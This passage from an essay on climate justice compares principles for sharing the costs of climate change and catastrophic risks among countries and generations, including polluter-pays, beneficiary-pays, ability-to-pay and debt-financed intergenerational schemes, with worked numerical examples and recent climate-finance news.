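Perhaps the Belgian should pay because she benefits from past emissions, whoever produced them. Suppose those emissions account for $20,000 of each person's yearly income in the rich country, $4,500 in the middle-income country and $300 in the poor one, where people benefit through imported medicines and machines. If countries paid in proportion to their total benefits, their shares would be $68 billion, $31 billion and $1 billion. Shue might leave out the poor country's benefits, because poor countries have mostly had to pay for what they received and have gone into debt to do so.

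People do not choose what they inherit, and Barry's toffee apple example suggests that a benefit nobody asked for creates no debt. A stolen painting may be a better comparison. An innocent heir should return it because someone else is worse off without it. But a painting is easy to identify, while a modern income depends on schools, laws and hard work as well as coal, so nobody can say how much of it came from emissions.

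The non-identity problem also arises here. If Europe had never industrialised, today's Belgians would not exist, so past emissions have not made them better off than they would otherwise have been. Someone who thinks beneficiaries should pay could count only the benefits people have received since they were born, from industry and infrastructure still in use. That seems reasonable, but it makes the benefits even harder to measure.

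*Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice* argues that philosophers were not justified in moving from making polluters pay to making beneficiaries pay. Using benefits to limit what polluters owe for harm they did not know they were causing, as Caney does, is easier to defend. This requires a rough estimate of the benefits only when they might be smaller than the damage.

Some people benefit from warming itself, such as a farmer in northern Canada with a longer growing season. The philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo and the economist Justin Leroux argue that these people should pay emitters for these gains, and that emitters should compensate the victims of warming. They call this the "Polluter Pays, Then Receives" principle. It would make emitters take account of all their effects on others, but many victims would object to a rule that rewards oil companies for better harvests in Canada.

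### Those who can afford it, and those who have too little

Shue gives another reason for rich countries to pay, which does not depend on history. He imagines three people who earn $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year in places where it takes $750 a year to survive. If each pays a third of their income towards a common project, the first two still have plenty, but the third has only $600 and cannot survive. An equal rate seems fair only if we ignore how much each person has left. Shue concludes that those with the most resources should normally contribute the most, at a higher rate if necessary.

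Shue also thinks that everyone should be guaranteed enough for a decent life when the world can easily provide it. Under this principle, poor people should be excused from paying, and rich countries that want poor countries to help limit warming should also help them meet their own urgent needs. Shue compares asking for their help without offering this support to asking a starving man to stop looking for food and help mend your roof, without promising him anything to eat.

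The same minimum protects subsistence emissions. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that today's rich countries were once poor too, so some of their early emissions may deserve the same protection. That might excuse a Lancashire weaver's coal fire in 1850, but it would excuse very little of what rich countries have emitted since 1950.

The usual objection to paying according to ability is that it penalises success. *Introducing Climate Ethics* (Blog of the APA, 2021) warns of perverse incentives if a country becomes able to pay more by doing something valuable, such as consuming less. Shue replies that people need some incentive to produce more, but not an unlimited one. The penalty can also be very small. If the three countries paid in proportion to income above $3,000 per person, a $1,000 rise in the middle-income country's income per person would raise its bill by only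 about $9 per person.

Rich people may also say that past emissions are not their fault. Caney answers that somebody blameless will bear the burden whatever happens. If the rich do not pay, either the poor will pay or the victims of climate change will suffer, and both have a stronger complaint than the rich. He would ask people whose wealth came about unjustly to pay more. Two equally rich people can both object that a tax reduces their freedom and incentive to work, but only one whose wealth came about justly can also object that she is entitled to it.

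These arguments may not persuade voters who think their duties end at the border. *International Law as a Basis for a Feasible Ability-to-pay Principle* (Kingston, 2021) notes that philosophers often compare rich states to a diner who should help someone taken ill at the same table. Sceptics can reply that states are not people and are often competitors. Kingston would therefore apply the ability-to-pay principle only to goals that states have already agreed to pursue together. This limit makes the principle easier to defend politically, but governments could keep their bills low by agreeing to very little.

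### How the shares compare

Caney combines two of these ideas. Polluters pay for their own emissions unless this would push them below a decent standard of living. The wealthy then pay for the rest, which includes emissions by the poor and by people who have died, and any warming that humans did not cause. In the example, suppose each billion tonnes accounts for $1 billion of the cost and polluters cannot be held liable for emissions before 1990. The rich country pays $25 billion and the middle-income country $28 billion for their own emissions since then, and they divide the remaining $47 billion according to income above $3,000 per person.

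| Principle | Rich country | Middle-income country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polluters pay, all emissions | 65 | 33 | 2 |
| Polluters pay, emissions since 1990 | 45 | 51 | 4 |
| Polluters pay, only for emissions above an equal share per person | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Beneficiaries pay | 68 | 31 | 1 |
| Share of total income | 61 | 37 | 2 |
| Share of income above $3,000 per person | 66 | 34 | 0 |
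| The same, but counting income above $20,000 twice | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| Caney's combination | 56 | 44 | 0 |

Shue noticed that his three principles all imply that wealthy industrial countries should bear the costs, at least at first. The table supports this conclusion for the rich country, which always pays at least $45 billion, and the poor country, which never pays more than $4 billion. But the middle-income country could pay anything from nothing to $51 billion, so the choice of principle matters most for countries like China.

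Caney's combination places a surprisingly heavy burden on the middle-income country. About $16 billion of its $44 billion is for the leftover costs, which come mostly from the rich country's early emissions. Asking more of those whose wealth has an unjust history would reduce the middle-income country's share. If the rich country's income counted double for that reason, the rich country would pay $62 billion and the middle-income country $38 billion.

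McLaughlin thinks ability to pay should play the main role and can also serve as a proxy for historical responsibility. The proxy works very well in the example, where the rich country pays $66 billion by one measure and $65 billion by the other. It would work badly for a country that had grown rich on hydropower, and McLaughlin allows exceptions where the result would be unfair.

National averages also hide inequality. Suppose half the people in the middle-income country earned $28,000 and half earned $2,000. Average income would still be $15,000, but if income above $20,000 counted twice, the country's share would rise from $24 billion to $30 billion. Its government should collect that money from the richer half.

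Different costs may also call for different principles. Vanderheiden, in *Globalizing Responsibility for Climate Change*, treats cutting emissions as a question of how to share the atmosphere fairly, and adaptation as a question of who is at fault for the damage. A country that fails to cut its emissions should then pay more for adaptation. But it should not be free to choose adaptation over cutting emissions, because it could build sea walls for its own people while its emissions kept harming everyone else.

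### A treaty that leaves no country worse off

The legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach think treaties are the wrong place to apply any of these principles. In *International Paretianism* (2013), they argue that a climate treaty should advance the interests of every state that joins it. They acknowledge that this rules out nearly all the major proposals, and urge other writers on climate justice to stop trying to use a climate treaty to right past wrongs or redistribute wealth. They favour redistribution in general, and want a climate treaty partly because it would help people in poor countries. But no one can force a state to sign, and a fair treaty will not protect anyone if the largest emitters reject it.

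Suppose the $100 billion would prevent damage worth $50 billion to the rich country, $60 billion to the middle-income country and $30 billion to the poor one. No country will pay more than it gains. Of the eight divisions in the table, only the one based on emissions since 1990 meets this condition. It would still meet it if the other two countries also paid the poor country's share, which would bring the rich country's bill to $47 billion and the middle-income country's to $53 billion. Sparing the poorest from paying can therefore be compatible with every country's interests.

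These results depend heavily on how much each country would gain. If the rich country expected to avoid $80 billion of damage, seven of the eight divisions would leave every country better off. A country whose citizens cared about foreigners might also count some of the foreigners' gains as its own.

The main weakness of this view is that it compares each country's position under a treaty with its position if everyone went on polluting, so victims may have to pay polluters to stop. For example, if the cost were split in proportion to gains, the poor country would pay $21 billion, or $214 for each of its people, who live on $1,500.

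Self-interest can also lead to redistribution. As Shue points out, if rich countries have no duty to help poor ones, poor countries have no duty to help with climate change either. They can ask for clean water and jobs in return for their cooperation. Posner and Weisbach's condition is therefore best seen as a limit on what negotiators can achieve. Negotiators still have to decide what is fair within that limit.

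### What countries have promised and paid

In 2009 rich countries promised to provide and raise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries deal with climate change. They first reached that amount in 2022, two years late, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). McLaughlin argues that rich countries that fail to do their share commit a further wrong by showing disrespect to people closely connected with the victims.

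At the 2024 climate summit in Baku, governments set a new climate finance goal for 2026 to 2035. ESG News reports that developed countries are to lead in raising at least $300 billion a year by 2035, within a wider target of $1.3 trillion from all sources. The smaller figure is close to the earlier estimate of the annual cost of reducing extreme poverty to 1%. But the goal does not assign a share to any country, which is what the principles are meant to do.

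The latest official figures do not show whether rich countries are on course. They provided and raised $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024, and the OECD will not publish its final report on 2025 until 2027. Abnett (2026), in *Wealthy countries' climate finance hit record high in 2024, OECD says*, warns that the 2025 total could be lower because of the Trump administration. More recently, Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, found that pledges of public money had dropped by more than 70% in 2026.

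The totals also overstate what rich countries give up. Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* criticises the large share of public money provided as loans. A government that lends $100 million and gets it back with interest gives up much less than one that donates $100 million. Low-income countries received only $9.6 billion in 2024, or 7% of the total. Middle-income countries emit more, so it makes sense to spend much of the money for cutting emissions there, but the guaranteed minimum would direct far more adaptation money to the poorest countries.

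The latest climate summit, COP31, ended in Antalya on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the final text, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Governments also failed to decide on a $120 billion target for adaptation. Carbon Brief adds that the UK is halving its climate finance.

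Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on the fossil-fuel language. They write for a campaign group critical of rich countries, and report that many developing countries would have accepted the text even though it was weak on finance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that even tripling present adaptation funding would meet less than a third of vulnerable countries' needs, according to Global Issues' *COP31* (2026).

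Courts may settle who should pay, something negotiators have failed to do. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, unanimously advised that states have legal duties to protect the climate under both treaties and general international law. A state that breaches these duties may have to compensate injured countries if they can show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and the harm.

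The opinion is not binding and does not divide the costs. It is narrower than Shue's principle because it holds that a state owes compensation for breaking a legal duty, not simply for emitting. That is closer to Vanderheiden's view that adaptation costs should depend on fault. The judges accepted that scientists can calculate each country's past and present contribution to emissions, but they did not set the date from which countries should have known that their emissions were harmful.

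Proving the link to a particular harm will be difficult. Caney cites a projection that the sea will rise by almost two metres in Bangladesh by 2100, of which only 70 centimetres would be due to human-caused climate change. A court would have to decide how much flooding those 70 centimetres caused, and then how much of that flooding was due to one country's unlawful emissions.

### When the danger is new

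Philosophers of climate justice have said little about how to share the cost of preventing human extinction. *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice* (McLaughlin 2024) explains that they usually start from a limit on warming and then ask who should pay to stay below it. Any plausible limit already rules out harms much smaller than extinction, so extinction never arises as a separate problem. Moellendorf's limit, for instance, forbids warming that would prolong poverty.

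That made sense if countries were going to respect the limit. Since they are not, McLaughlin thinks philosophers should reconsider, but doubts that humanity's survival, as something valuable in itself, would add much to the case for cutting emissions, because the suffering along the way is already a stronger reason.

People who study existential risk also treat blame differently from writers on climate justice, who have made historical blame one of their main subjects. McLaughlin quotes Toby Ord's warning that it "would be a disaster" to make protecting the future a divisive political issue. Avoiding blame may help build support for safety measures, but those measures still need funding.

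Engineered pandemics and advanced AI have no long history like that of carbon emissions, so they avoid two of the hardest problems in deciding who should pay for climate change: many past emitters are dead, and many did not know they were causing harm. The people developing the most powerful AI systems are alive and have been warned about the risks. Under Shue's principle, they should pay for the risks they impose on others without consent.

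They would have to pay in advance, however, because nobody could pay for a catastrophe afterwards. Suppose an AI company creates a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 5 billion people. At $1 million per life, the damage would be $5,000 trillion, far more than any company or government could afford. A yearly charge equal to the expected damage would be $5 billion. If the chance were one in 100,000, the charge would be $50 billion. Nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to choose between these figures.

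Charging the culprit works less well for pandemics. Laboratories and companies that make DNA to order could pay towards safety, but a terrorist group could not. Natural outbreaks have no culprit, like the part of climate change that humans did not cause, so Caney's reasoning suggests that the countries most able to pay should cover the cost.

Suppose the three countries now need $100 billion to make AI safer, and companies in the rich country create 90% of the risk, while the middle-income country creates the rest. If countries pay in proportion to the risk they create, the rich country pays $90 billion, the middle-income country pays $10 billion and the poor country pays nothing. If they pay in proportion to the number of lives protected in each country, the shares are $25 billion, $50 billion and $25 billion. Each person in the poor country would then pay $250, or two months' income, to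 reduce a risk that other countries created. This seems clearly unfair, even though the poor country might gain from the deal.

### Leaving the cost to others

Measures against global catastrophe protect people whether or not their country pays for them, so each country is better off if another one pays. Small countries have the most reason to leave the bill to others. On the earlier estimate, the measures would cost the United States about $2 million for each American life saved. If New Zealand, with about 5 million people, paid for the same measures, they would cost about $124 million for each New Zealand life saved. The United States therefore has good reason to act even if countries like New Zealand wait, although Shulman and Thornley note that a coalition can afford more than any one member.

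A rich country sometimes protects itself best by paying for safety abroad. Suppose stopping an outbreak depends on three countries all detecting it in time, and their chances of doing so are 90%, 90% and 50%. The chance that all three succeed is about 41%. Better laboratories that bring the weakest country up to 90% would raise that overall chance to 73%, while a perfect system in one of the others would raise it only to 45%. Posner and Weisbach could support this spending, because everyone gains.

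Poorer countries also need a share of the benefits. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO), complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. Under rules governments adopted in 2011, companies that use the WHO's flu network pay half its running costs. These rules make beneficiaries pay, and they avoid arguments about inheritance because the companies choose to use the network.

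Under the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. But governments left the detailed rules on sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex, and the 20% target does not bind companies that decline to take part. Poor countries that share samples of dangerous pathogens therefore cannot be sure of getting vaccines in return.

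Sharing decisions is harder. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk still treats who should take part in governing catastrophic risks as a research question. Climate institutions offer one model. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that developing countries will keep a majority on the 17-member board of the Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects that help poorer countries adapt to climate change. A similar board could decide how to spend an AI safety fund, but it would have much less power over the companies creating the risk unless the governments where they operate agreed to enforce its decisions.

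### What would settle the shares

Governments could resolve much of the climate dispute by choosing a date from which emissions count and deciding whether to measure them in total or per person. In the example, the middle-income country's share ranges from nothing to $51 billion depending on those two choices alone. Neither choice can be settled scientifically, but historians can help with the date by showing when governments received credible warnings. A court ruling in a compensation case would also give negotiators a figure to work from.

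Better estimates of what each country stands to lose would show how fair a voluntary treaty can be. Countries bargaining over who pays have a reason to understate their losses, so independent researchers should make these estimates and publish them before talks begin.

For AI and pandemics, governments need to agree on a goal before they can divide its cost. They could start with a specific goal, such as screening every order for synthetic DNA or testing the most powerful AI systems before release. Under Kingston's principle, richer countries would then pay more because all had agreed to the goal. Companies and laboratories could also report accidents and near misses to a common register, which would show over time who creates the most risk and should therefore pay the most.

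## Whether future people can be asked to pay

However countries divide the costs, people alive now pay them, although many who will benefit are not yet born. Broome and the economist Duncan Foley think later people could pay their share. In *A World Climate Bank* (2016), they argue that the world can control climate change without making anyone in any generation worse off, which Broome calls "efficiency without sacrifice". Rendall (2011), in *Climate Change and the Threat of Disaster*, defends the more modest idea of passing on part of the cost.

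Suppose prevention costs the present generation 10 and saves the future generation 30. If the future could hand back 12, both would gain:

| | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|
| No prevention | 0 | 0 |
| Present pays for prevention | −10 | +30 |
| Future hands back 12 | +2 | +18 |

If a cut in emissions costs the emitter 10 and is worth 30 to the people it protects, any payment between 10 and 30 would leave both better off. Such bargains exist because emitters ignore the harm they do to others. They keep emitting until one more tonne is worth almost nothing to them, so even a small payment would persuade them to cut back a little. But people in 2126 cannot send money or anything else to people in 2026.

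### How a payment can run backwards in time

Broome and Foley imagine that factories on Windward Island cover Leeward Island in smog. The wind is too strong for the Leeward Islanders to send anything back, so they cannot pay their neighbours to stop. But if the Windward Islanders regularly float gifts downwind, they can reduce the smog and compensate themselves by keeping some of the gifts.

The present generation also leaves later people things such as roads, cities and unused natural resources. It can build fewer roads and use the labour and materials to insulate houses and build wind farms. It need not consume less, and later people inherit fewer roads but a better climate. In the example, the present generation invests 12 less in ordinary projects, spends 10 of that on prevention and consumes the other 2.

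Governments can't simply order private investors to make this switch, so Broome and Foley would use government debt. When governments sell more bonds, interest rates rise, and some investors buy bonds instead of funding the least profitable private projects. Governments can spend the money on green investment and on compensating households for higher energy prices. They would also compensate owners of coal and oil, but for less than the full market value of their reserves, because burning all of those reserves would wreck the economy on which that value depends.

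Later taxpayers will repay later bondholders, so the debt itself only transfers money among future people. Future people as a whole bear a cost only because the present invested less for them. If people bought the bonds by cutting their own consumption instead of their investment, the present would bear the cost. A single country can borrow from foreigners and leave its descendants to repay them, but the world as a whole has no outside lender.

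Future people could also pay through pensions, even if the living planned to leave nothing behind. Suppose generation A pays 10 for prevention that saves generation C 30, and generation B overlaps with both. B gives A an extra 12 in pensions, and C later gives B an extra 12. A ends up 2 ahead, B breaks even and C is 18 ahead. But B has to trust C to pay, as in the chain of cooperation between workers and pensioners described earlier.

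### What the displaced investment would have earned

The example assumes that later people lose only the 12 that the present withholds. But if the present had invested that 12, it would have grown. If the benefit of prevention arrives in fifty years, the result depends heavily on the return:

| Yearly return on the displaced investment | What 12 would have become | Future's net gain from the scheme |
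|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | +18 |
| 1% | 20 | +10 |
| 2% | 32 | −2 |
| 3% | 53 | −23 |
| 5% | 138 | −108 |

In this case, later people gain only if the displaced investment would have earned less than about 1.85% a year. This is the opportunity-cost argument for using market returns as the discount rate. Efficiency without sacrifice therefore supports only prevention that returns more than the investment it replaces. That may be much less prevention than Stern's discount rate of 1.4% would support.

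Broome and Foley answer that higher interest rates eliminate the private projects with the lowest returns. That is a good answer for private projects such as warehouses and office blocks, but governments also borrow, and higher rates may lead them to cut spending on schools or research that earns no profit but does a lot of good. Rendall quotes the economists Lawrence Summers and Richard Zeckhauser, who would judge a climate programme more harshly if it crowded out basic science.

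Rendall replies that this matters only if people today have a duty to make their descendants richer. He thinks an inheritance equal to our own is the obvious standard, and expects later people to have more than that even if people today invest less. This is a reasonable view of what people today owe, but it means giving up the claim that nobody loses, because future people could be richer than people today and still poorer than they would have been without the scheme.

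### A model in which everyone gains

Economists have tested whether a carbon tax could benefit every generation. In *Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win* (2021), Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues treated the world as a single region and looked for the policy that would give all present and future generations the largest equal gain. In *Can Today's and Tomorrow's World Uniformly Gain from Carbon Taxation?* (2021), they then divided the world into 18 regions, each with 80 overlapping generations.

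The people in this model are selfish and have no wish to leave money to their heirs. Every region adopts a carbon tax that starts at $87.50 a tonne and rises by 1.4% a year. An international body such as the International Monetary Fund sells green bonds, uses the money to compensate some generations, and taxes others to service the debt. In the main scenario, which assumes high climate damage, the policy limits warming to 2.1 °C, compared with 3.1 °C by 2100 without it. The policy benefits everyone as much as a 4.3% increase in consumption in every year of their lives would.

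Getting the same gain for everyone takes enormous transfers:

| Generation | Net transfer as a share of lifetime consumption |
|---|---|
| Living and near-term generations in Russia, Eastern Europe and former Soviet Central Asia | Receive about 15% |
| Distant generations in the United States and China | Pay almost 15% |
| Distant generations in Brazil, the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa | Pay about 30% |
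| Indians born after 2200 | Pay about 40% |

Russians and Eastern Europeans receive the most because their industries use so much fossil fuel. Indians pay the most because climate change would otherwise hurt them the most. They are still better off than they would be without the policy, but few people would call this a fair way to share the cost.

Most of the 40% charge is unnecessary. When Kotlikoff and colleagues limited what any generation pays to 10% of its lifetime consumption, everyone whose payment was below the limit still gained 4.0%, and Indians born in 2285 gained 35.6%. The limit reduces other people's gains by only 0.3 percentage points, which is a strong reason to adopt it. The living also need much less than an equal share of the gain. If they received just enough to be no worse off, all later generations could gain 7.7%.

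These results depend on nearly everyone taking part. Without China, the equal gain would be about 60% smaller. A twenty-year delay would reduce it to 2.8%. The transfers depend only on a person's region and year of birth, so a Polish coal miner would receive the same compensation as a Polish banker of the same age and could easily lose overall.

### Paying polluters to stop

The Intergenerational Foundation, a British campaign group, argues in *On Borrowed Time* (2022) that borrowing to reach net zero violates the polluter-pays principle, because people alive now are causing the damage. Broome and Foley agree that their scheme does not remove the injustice. If you harm someone every day and she pays you to stop, you are both better off, but you have still wronged her. They deny that people alive now have any right to compensation for reducing their emissions.

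The scheme looks generous to future people only when compared with a world in which the present generation keeps polluting. If future people have a claim not to suffer the damage, they are entitled to the whole 30, and the present generation takes 12 of it. In *The threat of intergenerational extortion* (2017), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner sees a danger of extortion in proposals like this and warns against buying off, or even joining, an "intergenerational climate Mafia". The incentives are bad, because a generation that threatened to do 60 of damage instead of 30 could charge its successors twice as much and still claim to have made them better off.

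Rendall gives a better reason for charging later people. He thinks it is unfair for one generation to pay for everything just because it is alive when the problem becomes urgent, especially if its descendants will be much richer. This reason does not depend on what the living threaten to do. He compares climate change to a just war, which later generations can fairly be asked to help pay for. His argument supports a smaller payment than Broome and Foley's. If future people gave back 6 instead of 12, present people would bear a cost of 4 and future people would keep 24.

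Rendall's reason does not justify charging people who will still be poor in 2126, or anyone whom climate change has made poorer than people are today. Some critics add that governments should not use later people's wealth against them twice. If a government has already chosen weaker emissions cuts because later people will be richer, it has left them with more damage. It then needs a different reason to charge them for the cuts it does make.

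The scheme also runs into the non-identity problem. In a reply published with the 2022 version of *A World Climate Bank*, Arrhenius points out that economists' usual test of whether anyone ends up worse off assumes the same people exist either way. Broome and Foley's revised test requires the living to leave resources at least as good as before, but if the same resources had to support twice as many people, each would have half as much. Arrhenius concludes that any workable version of the test needs a moral view about how to weigh the number of people against how well they live, whereas Broome and Foley had hoped to rely on self-interest.

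### Second best to justice

Broome and Foley accept Stern's and Nordhaus's conclusion that the best policy would require some sacrifice from the living. They propose a second-best policy because years of failed negotiations have convinced them that governments will not agree to that sacrifice, and they think holding out for it would make "the best the enemy of the good". They would also give most of the present generation's gains to poor people and those who have emitted little, so that the policy reduces some injustice.

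Arrhenius doubts that reformers need to satisfy everyone. Universal suffrage, for example, was introduced while some people still had an interest in opposing it. He accepts that governments may have to buy off some fossil-fuel interests, repugnant as that is. But governments can also threaten to nationalise companies or pass laws against them, which would lower the price of buying them off.

Whether the scheme is better for future people depends on what would happen without it. In the example, the scheme gives them 18. Without it, they could expect 15 if there were a 50% chance that the present would pay for prevention itself, and 21 if the chance were 70%. The scheme is therefore better for them only if the chance is below 60%. Given how climate negotiations have gone so far, it is hard to believe that governments are that likely to pay the full cost. But an offer of compensation could make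 governments less willing to carry out the cuts they already plan.

Maltais (2015), in *Making Our Children Pay for Mitigation*, accepts that borrowing would be better than the status quo but doubts that it would motivate people alive today as much as its supporters suppose. Voters who object to wind farms or petrol taxes may still object even if future generations repay the bonds.

### Who can borrow for long enough

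Carbon dioxide affects the climate for centuries, but a fifty-year bond counts as long-term. Broome and Foley think only a few governments could borrow on reasonable terms for 300 years. They therefore propose a World Climate Bank, which would sell very long bonds and pay the interest from carbon taxes and a share of its members' other revenue. To stop countries from leaving, they would make membership a condition of belonging to the World Trade Organization, the IMF and the World Bank.

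Poor countries usually pay more to borrow. If a country borrowed $10 billion and repaid it all after thirty years, it would owe about $18 billion at 2% interest and about $101 billion at 8%. Broome and Foley's plan could make this worse, because it works by raising interest rates around the world. If rates rose by one percentage point, a poor country that had to refinance $10 billion would pay another $100 million a year in interest, whether or not it had borrowed for climate policy.

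The economist Kenneth Rogoff argues that developing countries need finance on much easier terms than markets offer. He proposes a World Carbon Bank to coordinate this aid and provide technical help (Rogoff 2021). Rendall would have rich countries pass part of the cost to their own descendants and spend the money on cutting emissions both at home and in poor countries. This is the fairest version of the idea, because people in 2126 whose families are rich today would pay, and the descendants of Malawian farmers would not. It also differs greatly from a scheme in which Indians born after 2200 pay the most.

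Rich countries may not all be able to borrow at once. In *Public debt and intergenerational ethics* (2021), Rendall suggests that one country or a small group could go first by borrowing to fund research on clean technology. That seems a sensible first step, since other countries could use the results without taking on the debt.

### Borrowing to prevent a catastrophe

Rendall compares cutting emissions to buying life insurance. A parent with a good job expects to leave a large inheritance, but an early death and a market crash would leave the family with nothing. If she saves less to pay the premiums, her children will probably inherit a little less, but they will not be destitute if things go badly. Rendall thinks this is fair to the children, and that it would be wrong to skimp on the insurance.

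Most people who pay for insurance never need it, and the same can be true of future generations who pay for prevention. Suppose prevention again costs the present 10 and the future repays 12, but it now cuts the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point. If the catastrophe would cost the future 3,000, the average benefit is still 30. But in 99 out of 100 possible futures, the measures make no difference and later people are 12 poorer. Even in the one future where the measures work, people may never know it. The policy improves everyone's prospects, but almost any actual future generation could truthfully say that it paid and got nothing in return.

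Later voters might therefore refuse to service the debt. Kotlikoff and colleagues raise the same worry about their green bonds, since people may stop paying once climate change is no longer a threat. Refusing would take money only from the bondholders of 2126, because the people of 2026 would already have spent what they borrowed. But today's lenders may foresee a refusal and demand a higher interest rate, or not lend at all.

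Extinction is less of a problem for lenders than it seems, because no lenders would be left to miss the money, and shares and houses would be worthless too. A disaster with survivors is harder to deal with, because they might owe money when they most needed food and medicine. Governments could write the bonds so that payments stopped after a global catastrophe, though lenders would charge more for this.

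The polluter-pays objection does not apply to natural dangers. Nobody alive today created the asteroid threat, so asking later generations to share the cost of asteroid defence is no more extortionate than asking them to share the cost of a dam. The objection applies fully to dangerous AI systems, because the companies that create the risk could pay now.

Most measures against catastrophe do not need to be financed by future people. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the benefits to living Americans alone would justify the cost of their package. Charging future people makes more sense for refuges and other projects that mainly benefit later generations, or if governments decide to spend several percent of output a year on safety.

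### What would show whether it could work

Economists most need to know what people give up when they buy the bonds. They could study earlier surges in government borrowing, such as those during wars and the COVID-19 pandemic, and measure how much private investment, public investment and consumption each fell. If consumption fell most, people alive at the time bore most of the cost. If investment fell most, economists would still have to estimate what the lost investment would have earned, including returns that no investor receives, such as the benefits of basic science.

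A few governments could also jointly sell a 100-year climate bond backed by carbon-tax revenue. The interest rate would show how much lenders trust governments to keep paying. If lenders demanded 4% after inflation, a plan for a World Climate Bank to sell 300-year bonds would look hopeless.

Researchers could test the political claim more cheaply by offering voters the same climate programme, funded by taxes in one version and by long-term debt in the other, to see whether debt raises support enough to matter. They should also ask supporters of the tax-funded version whether they would still be willing to pay if they knew that later generations could be charged instead. If many changed their minds, borrowing would be replacing sacrifices that people were ready to make.
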